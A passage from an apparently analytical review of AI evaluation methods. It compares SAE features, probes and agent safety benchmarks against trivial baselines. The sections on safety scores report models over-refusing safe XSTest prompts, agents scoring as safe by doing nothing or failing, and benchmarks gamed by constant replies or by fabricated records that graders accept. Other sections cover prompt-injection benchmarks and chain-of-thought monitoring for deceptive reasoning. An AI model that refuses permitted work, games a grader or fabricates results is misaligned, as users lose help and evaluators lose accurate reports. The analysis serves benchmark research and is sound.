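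The do-nothing score also matters for interpreting the paper's other tests. On a later layer of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 on editing, and its controls scored between 0.491 and 0.509. On Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE scored 0.533, and the controls scored between 0.482 and 0.519. The scores are close because hardly any of the edits worked, so these cases provide little evidence about whether the features are real.

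The trained SAEs do better in the statistical tests in the paper's appendix than its summary suggests. Across two designs, three model layers and five versions of the controls, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs each. On explained variance it was significantly better in all 30.

### Noise in the measures

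*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides another way to judge the small gaps. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single scores must be for noise to be an unlikely explanation. This threshold, about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the repeated scores, was 0.016 for interpretability, 0.035 for probing with one feature and 0.012 for probing with five.

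By that standard, the interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real, and so is the gap of 0.052 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder on five-feature probing. The gap of 0.029 on single-feature probing is too small to meet the standard. These thresholds are minimums because they account for noise in the test but not for random variation between SAE training runs.

Chanin found worse problems with two other common measures, which test whether switching off certain features removes one concept without harming others. At some settings, the scores fell during training, so an untrained SAE would have scored higher than a finished one. On synthetic data, a perfect SAE built from the known features scored lower on one of these measures than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

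Both studies therefore attribute much of the problem to the scores. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how the field evaluates SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three controls alongside it and report the gap on each measure.

### How much the soft-frozen control can learn

The strongest-looking results in the paper depend on treating the soft-frozen decoder as random. An SAE can represent a feature exactly only if one of its directions can reach that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the control cannot be learning meaningful directions and must be combining nearly random ones efficiently.

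The calculation rules out an exact match but leaves room for a partial one. A direction d that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u can be any direction perpendicular to r. Training is free to choose u. If a true feature is perpendicular to the starting point, as nearly all directions approximately are in a space this large, d can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so 0.6 is some 29 times the usual chance level.

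An appendix to the paper tightens the limit, which shows how much this freedom matters. The next table combines those results with the scores of a fully frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions. The second column follows from the geometry and is not in the paper. The frozen decoder in the earlier table used random directions drawn to resemble real activations. Its explained variance was much higher, at 0.570, but its single-feature probing and editing scores were similar.

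| Minimum cosine with the random start | Highest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Loosening the limit from 1 to 0.95 raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and editing from 0.562 to 0.681. Most of the benefit of training the directions therefore came from a movement of about 18 degrees. This gain is hard to explain if the control succeeds through random coverage, because the fully frozen decoder has just as much coverage. A more natural reading is that the small learned part accounts for most of the control's success on these two measures.

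The limit hardly affected single-feature probing scores, and the fully frozen decoder scored slightly higher than all three soft-frozen versions. The paper's case against single-feature probing as a measure is therefore strong. Its case against editing is weaker, because editing scores fell a long way when the decoder's directions were frozen.

### Testing against a population of random networks

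All three controls randomize part of the SAE and leave the language model intact. Researchers can instead randomize the model and apply the method unchanged, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for doing this routinely. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed parts of the salmon's brain apparently responding to the emotions in the photos, because it involved many tests and no correction for their number.

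The paper cites similar results for most kinds of AI interpretability, including work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on language models with random weights and got features that seemed meaningful. Its remedy is a hypothesis test with four steps:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score T, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Build B random versions of the network with the same architecture.
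3. Repeat the whole analysis on each random version, including training a new probe.
4. Count how many random versions score at least T, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (B + 1).

A small p means random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. Adding 1 counts the trained network as one more draw from the random population, which keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level for any number of random versions, B. With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

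Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones using a model's activations, and the probe is right 78% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model seems to represent sentiment. The researcher then repeats the analysis on 20 random networks. Eighteen of the new probes score between 65% and 77%, and the other two score 79% and 80%, so p = (1 + 2) / (20 + 1) = 0.14, which is not significant.

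Random networks can score this well because the input already contains the answer. Words such as "dreadful" indicate a review's sentiment. Random weights scramble the words without erasing them, and a probe can learn to undo some of the scrambling.

The same thing happened with BERT, an older Google language model, in the paper's own experiment on film reviews. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. In a second experiment, on parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random versions.

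A third experiment tested whether the small model Pythia-160M represents where places are. The random versions kept the trained model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words before the layers process them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better, and the difference at the last layer was about 25 standard deviations. The model's layers therefore add some geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

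Comparing a model with a fully random network tests whether training added anything, while comparing it with one that keeps the trained embeddings isolates the contribution of the later layers. Reporting only "p < 0.05 against random networks" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which kind of network was used. A high p-value doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. For example, BERT's later layers showed a clear upward trend on sentiment relative to the random versions, and a larger or harder test might have detected a difference.

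Passing the test is also a low bar, as the paper acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations can pass. It gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either component reproduces the network's output perfectly with the other switched off, so an explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both pass. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which the explanation that mentions only B fails to predict.

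### Steering and detecting concepts

Beating a random network shows that an explanation contains some information about the trained one. Someone who wants to use the explanation also needs to know whether an easier method would do the job better. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simple methods on two tasks: detecting whether a text contains a concept, and steering a model to include the concept in its replies. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

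One of the simple methods, difference-in-means, needs no training beyond an average:

w = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

To detect the concept, the method multiplies each number in a new activation by the matching number in w and adds up the results. To steer the model, it adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes. In the prompting baseline for steering, which is simpler, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

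A language model gave each steered reply three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero. An unsteered model would therefore score close to zero, because its replies would seldom mention the concept.

| Method | Labeled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
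|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's new method | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | not applicable |

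Most of the gap between 0.942 and 0.695 in the detection result comes from how the SAE's feature was chosen, so the result is less damaging to SAEs than it looks. Most of the methods that outscored the basic SAE learned from 144 labeled examples per concept, while the basic SAE relied on a machine-written label from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of SAE features. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the best feature, the SAE's score rose to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a suitable feature, but the published label pointed to the wrong one or described it badly.

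Word counts scored 0.914 without using the model's activations. The test texts were written by a language model instructed to include the concept, and it evidently tended to use telltale words. The best method scored only 0.028 higher than word counts, so this part of the benchmark provides little evidence of how well any method reads a model's internals.

Steering has no such leak, and prompting clearly won there. Its lead grew with model size, as its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one while the SAE scores barely changed. Methods that were better at detection weren't necessarily better at steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAE, and choosing SAE features with labeled examples slightly lowered their steering score.

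Chanin cites similar results from other researchers. In a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even when data were scarce or the labels noisy. In a report, Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a safety-related task.

### A partial rebuttal

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels had limited the SAEs' performance. They labeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post and looked for the tag that best matched that pattern. After removing rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. They then used 20 test instructions and cross-validation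 to choose a separate steering strength for each feature.

On the larger Gemma model, steering with features from several forums scored about as well as the LoRA results that Wu and colleagues had published, and much better than the original SAE result. The paper's full title says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but its text reports only that they nearly match LoRA and still do worse than prompting.

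Even the parity with LoRA is uncertain, because the LoRA scores come from the original 500 concepts, while the SAE scores come from Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier for a model to understand. LoRA might also have improved if Jørgensen and Hansen had trained it on the tags.

They also list their separate steering strengths as a difference from the original benchmark, which they say used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best strength for every concept, so this probably explains little of the improvement. Randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia labels still steered poorly in the new experiments, at about the level the original benchmark had found, so the gain came mainly from the choice of features and labels.

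That choice changes the task, because the original benchmark starts from a concept and tests whether each method can produce it, while the new procedure starts from the dictionary and keeps the features that match a tag unusually well. The new procedure shows that some SAE features have the effects their labels describe, which matters to a researcher studying the model. But it doesn't show a developer who needs to control a particular behavior that the dictionary has a suitable feature. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a kind of controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

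One objection to the prompting baseline is that it is somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow prompts. This is a good reason not to treat a loss to prompting as proof that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are meaningless. But the objection doesn't help someone choosing a method of control, because the models people use have had that training.

### Finding differences between two models

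SAEs might have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Developers often need to know how a new version of a model behaves differently from the old one, including in ways that no existing test covers. An SAE can help with this search, called model diffing, by revealing features that distinguish the two models, without anyone naming a concept in advance.

The simple baseline is to have a language model read both sets of replies. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one version. For each of many requests, a language model receives one reply from model A and several from model B, and lists properties that only A's reply has. Because the combined lists can be too long to process at once, the language model summarizes them in batches and estimates how much more often each property appears in one model's replies than in the other's.

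Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the SAE method with plain reading of the models' replies. They assessed whether the reported differences held up on new data, how interesting they were and how abstract they were. An improved version of the reading method performed about as well as the SAE method, and the differences it found were usually more abstract. An abstract difference, such as a tendency to flatter the user, is often more useful to a safety team than a preference for certain words. The reading method is also preferable when results are similar because it requires neither a trained SAE nor access to a model's activations.

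### Written reasoning and the accuracy of the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers would like to monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, which works only if the text is faithful to how the model reached its answer. One common test of faithfulness measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. If a model gives the same answer without writing out its reasoning, the written steps may not have contributed to the answer.

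Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, identified a flaw in this measure. A weak model may favor one option, such as (A), and so give the same answer with or without reasoning. The measure then scores its reasoning as unfaithful, although the cause is only its preference for (A). After they corrected for such preferences, small models looked much less unfaithful, and accuracy alone accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in models' faithfulness scores (R² = 0.74).

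The correlation doesn't prove that the measure is worthless, since capable models might really differ from weak ones in how they use reasoning. Settling this requires an independent judgment of faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses human judgments of individual chains of thought and reports how well each automatic method agrees with them. Agreement is measured by kappa, on which perfect agreement scores 100 and giving the same answer every time scores 0.

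On a set of logic questions, several methods scored below zero. Cutting the reasoning short to see whether the answer changes scored −11 for Llama 3.1 8B, −15 for Qwen2.5 7B, 2 for GPT-4o and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inserting a mistake into the reasoning scored higher, from 6 to 30. These scores are very noisy. Random guessing should average zero, but it scored −15 for Llama, so most of the negative scores could be due to chance. The best result, 30 for GPT-4o, is harder to attribute to chance.

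Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used the same human judgments to test a simple predictor that labels the reasoning unfaithful whenever the final answer is wrong. Its AUROC was 0.696, as good as or better than every purpose-built metric in the comparison. Only a language model prompted to judge the reasoning did better, at 0.782.

The rule works because 69% of the unfaithful chains of thought led to wrong answers. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so an AUROC of 0.696 implies that about 30% of the faithful chains also led to wrong answers. The rule can't serve as a monitor because it requires knowing the correct answer, and it would miss a model that reasons deceptively but answers correctly. It is meant to show how much of a metric's score might come from detecting errors.

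To remove that clue, Angdembay and colleagues scored right and wrong answers separately. Among right answers, the purpose-built metrics had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67, so they detect something besides errors. Among wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful reasoning was, none did detectably better than chance. The language-model judge scored 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. The human judgments might have the same problem to some extent, because people who can see that an answer is wrong may be quicker to call its reasoning unfaithful.

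Newer metrics use a model's internals to measure how information flows from the question through the reasoning to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several of these metrics on two models, using separate labels of what each model put into words to establish which was more faithful. Every metric showed a statistically significant difference between the models, but one ranked the less faithful model higher. The paper reduced that metric to a supporting role and relied mainly on metrics that had ranked the pair correctly. With only two models, however, a random ranking would also be correct half the time.

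## Safety scores earned by refusing, flagging everything or ignoring the question

A program that refuses every request or flags every case can earn a high safety score. On R-Judge, for example, labeling every agent log unsafe scores 0.690.

### Flagging every case

R-Judge reports F1, a common score for classifiers that look for one kind of case. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe cases that the classifier flags:

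F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that a share π of all cases is unsafe and a rule flags every case. Its recall is 1, because it misses nothing. Its precision is π, because the cases it flags are simply all the cases. Substituting these values gives the floor:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

The version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues audited in July 2026 has 571 logs, of which 301 are unsafe. The unsafe share π is therefore 0.527, and flagging every log gives the floor, an F1 of 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690. A rule that flags a random share r of the logs has the same precision but a recall of only r, so its F1 is 2πr / (π + r). This rises with r, so flagging everything scores highest among the rules that ignore the logs' contents. Flagging half of the logs at random would score about 0.51.

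The F1 score from flagging every log depends heavily on the share of logs that are unsafe. It would be 0.10 if 5% were unsafe and 0.95 if 90% were. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore weak on R-Judge but would be very good on a test where unsafe cases are rare.

Writing F1 in terms of counts shows how a model with real skill can score below the floor:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

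The score does not include the number of safe logs that the model correctly clears. Balanced accuracy does, because it averages the share of unsafe logs caught and the share of safe logs cleared. A rule that flags everything therefore gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. A rule that flags a random share r of the logs catches r of the unsafe ones and clears 1 − r of the safe ones, so it also gets 0.5.

For the six real models, the table's first and last columns come from the audit. The two middle columns are calculated from those and may be off by about 0.01 because of rounding.

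| Model | Safe logs cleared | Unsafe logs caught | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 62% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79% | 39% | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Nemo | 80% | 46% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| o3-mini | 97% | 55% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 84% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Llama 3.1 8B labels nearly every log unsafe and gets about the same F1 as o3-mini, which is far better at telling safe logs from unsafe ones. GPT-4.1 nano and Mistral Nemo are also better at this than Llama 3.1 8B, but they score well below the F1 that comes from labeling every log unsafe. Their low scores are due to a flaw in F1 as a measure of this ability.

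Claude 3 Haiku is a different case because the problem lies in the system as well as the score. Wang and colleagues count all five models below the floor as able to discriminate, but Haiku's balanced accuracy of 0.51 could easily come from guessing, since the sampling error with 571 logs is about 0.02.

F1's bias toward recall is reasonable when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. But someone who has the resources to treat every log as unsafe doesn't need a model to read them. A monitor is useful only if it reduces the number of logs that people have to check, which depends on how many safe logs it clears.

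The choice of score also changes what R-Judge seems to measure. Across 20 models, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with results on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, while the share of safe logs cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. More knowledgeable models were mainly better at catching unsafe logs, which a developer who looked only at F1 might mistake for better judgment of safety overall.

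### Agents that stop at once or fail

An idle agent gets a perfect safety score on AgentHarm, and it would also get one on the test in *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That test puts an agent into a simulated task that has reached a risky point and judges whether its next action is safe. An agent ends its run by replying "Final Answer", and Zhou, Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that always gave this reply would be 100% safe and completely useless.

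The eight unmodified models that Zhou and colleagues tested acted safely in only 12% to 38% of scenarios on the first try. To build the scenarios, the researchers ran a simulated task until an agent did something unsafe, then kept the history up to that point. The models therefore faced situations in which another model had already failed, so these rates don't estimate how often they would do harm in ordinary use. This is a legitimate stress test, and the poor results are partly due to the models themselves, but the gap between 38% and 100% is not very informative because a model can raise its score by doing nothing.

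Zhou and colleagues then trained four open-weight models on examples of safe actions, which raised their first-try safety to between 58% and 78%. To check whether the training had taught the models to give up more often, people read complete runs and judged whether the agent had done what the user asked. The success rate rose for all four models on both sets of scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 40% to 92% on one set and from 30% to 74% on the other.

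This is good evidence that the trained agents did not just stop immediately, but weaker evidence that they stayed useful in general, because the requests came from the same risk scenarios and some were malicious. A separate set of ordinary, harmless tasks would have tested general usefulness better.

An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection by hiding instructions in the output of an agent's tools. Llama 3.1 8B produced a valid response on only 116 of the 300 items that Wang and colleagues used. Its robustness is 74% if the invalid responses count as safe, 12% if they count as successful attacks, and 32% if they are left out.

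Llama 3.1 8B also had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models in the audit's main comparison, at 0.89. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the agent attempts it and fails, so some of that score probably reflects inability. Safety of this kind is likely to disappear when a developer makes the model more capable.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use the web. Agents started following the attackers' instructions in up to 86% of cases but often failed to complete them. WASP's developers called this "security by incompetence".

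Li and colleagues surveyed 40 benchmarks of agent safety to see whether each also measures useful work. They classed 24 of them, or 60%, as measuring only unsafe behavior. On these, an idle agent can score as well as a careful one. Another 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in a single score, and one tests for refusals of legitimate requests.

The 60% may be slightly too high. Li and colleagues note that a few benchmarks fall near the boundary between categories, and they put each in the closest one. AgentHarm is arguably such a case. They put it in the safety-only group, although its developers also released harmless versions of its tasks. Running both versions shows whether an agent declines the harmful tasks in particular or fails at everything.

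### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

The usual repair is to test a model on two sets of requests, one that it should refuse and one that it should answer. XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024), has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 prompts that really are unsafe. A simple way to combine the two halves is

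paired score = (share of unsafe prompts refused) + (share of safe prompts answered) − 1

A program that refuses everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and one that answers everything also scores 0. A perfect model scores 1. Peirce applied the same calculation to Finley's tornado forecasts, with tornado warnings in place of refusals.

Wang and colleagues ran XSTest on up to 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models refused 83% to 100% of the unsafe prompts. Refusing everything would score 100% on those prompts, so no model can beat that baseline on them. Of the safe prompts, Claude 3 Haiku refused 60%, o3-mini refused 30%, and every other model refused 15% or less.

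Given these ranges, Claude 3 Haiku would get a paired score between 0.23 and 0.40, o3-mini between 0.53 and 0.70, and every other model at least 0.68. All of them beat the program that refuses everything. Haiku's many refusals of safe prompts are a fault in the system, separate from the fault a score would have if it used only the unsafe half.

Models now all refuse nearly every prompt in the unsafe half of XSTest, so it no longer helps to tell them apart. A harder set would include disguised harmful requests and harmless requests in the same disguises, as the later BELLS test of misuse filters did. Weighting the two halves equally is also a choice, and a company whose chatbot could help someone build a weapon might reasonably accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one dangerous answer.

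OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea on a larger scale. It has 80,000 harmless prompts that models might wrongly refuse, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts. In their tests, models that rejected more of the toxic prompts generally rejected more of the harmless ones too. A high refusal rate on toxic prompts could therefore come from general caution as well as better judgment.

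That pattern did not appear in the agent tests. Among 17 models, Wang and colleagues found essentially no correlation (−0.01) between AgentHarm safety and refusals of safe XSTest prompts. AgentHarm safety did correlate with resistance to jailbreaks, at 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. Both results suggest that models usually earn high AgentHarm scores through something more specific than refusing everything. But with only 17 models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation with over-refusal.

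A paired test for agents must also measure whether they complete their tasks. ST-WebAgentBench, which tests agents on business websites, uses a score called completion under policy. It counts a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking any applicable rule, so an agent that does nothing scores zero.

However, a joint score can hide the difference between declining a task and breaking a rule to complete it. If two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks within the rules, both score 60%, even if the first declines the remaining 40 and the second completes them by breaking a rule. Only the second has done anything dangerous, so readers need the number of violations next to the joint score.

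AgentDojo, another benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, reports safety and task completion separately. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 69% of its legitimate tasks when not attacked and 50% under attack. A safety-only score would not show this loss, because an attack can stop an agent from working without making it do anything harmful.

### An idle agent on τ-bench

Even a test of useful work can reward an agent for doing nothing. In τ-bench, from the customer-service AI company Sierra, an agent talks to a simulated customer and may change records in an airline's or a shop's database. It has to follow a written policy, so it should turn down some requests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks,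 more than the 35% of airline tasks that an agent built on GPT-4o had passed.

The grader passes the idle agent because of how it defines success:

1. It applies the reference solution to a fresh copy of the database.
2. It checks whether the agent's final database matches that copy.
3. If the task requires the agent to tell the customer something, it checks whether the agent's messages contain the required text.

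If a customer asks to change a ticket that the policy says can't be changed, the right response is to refuse, so the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes without reading the request or the policy if the task has no required text.

The score is mainly at fault, because it is based on the final state and not on how the agent got there. But the comparison also reveals a weakness in the GPT-4o agent. The idle agent passed 19 of the airline test's 50 tasks, or 38%, and any agent that left the database alone on those 19 would have scored at least as high. The GPT-4o agent scored lower, so it must have failed some of them, most likely by making a change that the policy forbade. For every task it passed that did need a change, it must have failed one more of those 19.

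More recent agents do better, though by less than their raw scores suggest. In the table *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), nine agents have accuracies from 32.0% to 58.8%. Two of them score below the idle agent's 38%. With that 38% as the floor, the best agent has a skill of (0.588 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.34 and the worst has −0.10.

The original airline test also has known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of its 50 tasks, according to HAL's *Benchmark* page for it. HAL offers a cleaned set of the other 26, and the *Benchmark* page for that set lists the reasons for excluding tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. The list doesn't include tasks that an idle agent passes, so the floor needs to be measured separately for the cleaned set.

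The free passes can also distort comparisons between real agents. HAL ran nine models in two agent programs, one written for τ-bench and one for general use. On the 41 airline tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the general program scored 13 points lower. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the general program often ended conversations without triggering the grader. Only 51% of its runs were graded, and the rest were recorded as failures.

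When Liu graded the missing runs by τ-bench's rule, the general program's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap closed. But most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, which an agent can pass by leaving the database untouched. On tasks that require a change, where an idle agent always fails, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Each of the 23 newly passed runs on those tasks contained the required change, so the original grading had missed real successes. This smaller gain is better evidence of ability than the overall gain, and τ-bench results would be easier to interpret if every leaderboard separately reported accuracy on tasks that require a change.

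The developers have revised the benchmark several times. Its successor, τ²-bench, kept the airline and retail tasks, and Sierra says it has since included many fixes suggested by the community. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes how the grading changed between versions. Version 1.0.0, released in March 2026, still grades airline tasks by the final database and the required text. For 112 of the 114 retail tasks, the grading also includes a step in which a language model checks statements against the conversation, but only 40 tasks have any statements to check.

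An idle agent could therefore still pass some tasks in that version, although the share may no longer be 38%. Liu found that version 1.0.0 had substantially changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When the new criteria were applied to 800 older runs, 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

Version 2.0.0 followed on 19–20 October 2026. Mitra and Saluja (2026) note in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* that scores from this version are not comparable with those from the 1.x versions. That doesn't establish whether an idle agent now fails, so the fix remains unconfirmed. Running an idle agent on the new tasks would confirm or rule out the fix and take almost no effort.

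On the earlier τ²-bench versions, the floor matters more for some tasks than for others. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests hosted by the UK AI Security Institute, lists GPT-5 at 58.0% on airline tasks and 82.5% on retail. If the original floors of 38% and 6% still applied, its skill would be 0.32 on airline tasks and 0.81 on retail. Mitra and Saluja report 82.9% on retail for a model with only 9 billion parameters, which is far too high to come from idle passes alone.

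### Answers that ignore the question

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to judge which of two replies to a request is better. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a program giving the same reply to all 805 requests achieved a win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. The scoring failed only under deliberate attack, since ordinary fixed replies won less than 1% of the time.

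Even when nobody is attacking a benchmark, its score can reward the form of an answer. ComtradeBench asks an agent to download trade records from an unreliable source, remove duplicates and submit the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8 on it, while agents built on two leading models each scored 97.5. The benchmark's own software did the difficult steps for every agent.

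Its grader then checked whether the submission was well formed and consistent with the agent's own report, but never compared the records with the true ones. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones, so the score can't show whether an agent fabricates data. An empty submission with a tidy report scored 0.648.

Zhang and colleagues fixed both faults by leaving the difficult steps to the model and grading the records against the truth. The eight models they retested then scored between 0.974, for Claude Fable 5, and 0.000, for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. The original test and score had produced the near-tie with the script and hidden complete failures by some systems.

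The answer options in a multiple-choice test can also give away which one is right. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and a colleague showed that a short series of rules could choose the right answer on this test 79.6% of the time without using the question. With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

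In an invented example, the options are "You will go blind", "Your eyesight will get permanently worse", "Your eyes will become weaker" and "Nothing in particular will happen". The first three are versions of one popular belief, so the fourth is probably correct whatever the question was. People who write wrong answers for a test about misconceptions will tend to produce this pattern.

The test is flawed because a program can get a high score for truthfulness without knowing any facts. The 79.6% measures how often someone who has studied the test can pick the true answer from the options alone, not whether any particular language model used the same clues. TruthfulQA's developers responded with a version that offers only two options per question, one true and one false, so the true answer can no longer stand out from a group of similar false ones. A model that does much worse, relative to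 guessing, on the new version probably relied on that pattern.

The same kind of leak has the opposite effect on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, where a lower score is safer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed hazardous biology from the training data of language models and used WMDP to check what the models still knew. They found that models could answer roughly a third of its 1,273 biology questions from the answer options alone, and built a cleaned set without those questions.

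Suppose a model knows no hazardous biology but picks up every clue in the options. It would correctly answer the third of the questions that can be solved from those clues and guess the rest at 25%, scoring about 50% overall. A developer who expected an ignorant model to score 25% would conclude that removing the data had largely failed. The fault would lie in the test, and the right fix is to use the cleaned set.

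Dropping every question that a model can answer from the choices alone makes it harder to score well by using clues, but it may also remove some good questions. A model that knows biology can sometimes recognize the only accurate statement among four without seeing the question, which shows real knowledge.

A program that always answers "A" gets about 25% on WMDP, so it looks as safe as a model with no dangerous knowledge, as would a model damaged by its training. Cleaning the benchmark cannot fix this. Developers therefore need to report a test of harmless knowledge alongside WMDP, since a model that has lost only the hazardous material should still do well on ordinary biology.

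## Hospital and driving systems compared with simple rules

When a hospital or driving system does worse than a simple rule, people can get hurt. Simple rules are also real alternatives in these fields. Nurses already use simple warning scores, and a UN regulation uses a model of a careful human driver as a benchmark for automated lane-keeping.

### Adding up points for vital signs

Most hospital patients who suddenly get worse have abnormal vital signs first. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the UK's Royal College of Physicians publishes, gives each of seven observations between 0 and 3 points. A nurse can add them up by hand. Here is an invented patient:

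| Observation | Range worth 0 points | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 36.1–38.0 °C | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 |

The usual thresholds are 5 for moderate risk and 7 for high risk, so this patient needs an emergency assessment even though no single reading is extreme. A weakness of the score is that it uses only current readings, so a patient whose pulse has been 112 for years gets the same two points as one whose pulse has risen to 112 from 75 that morning.

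### Six warning scores on the same patients

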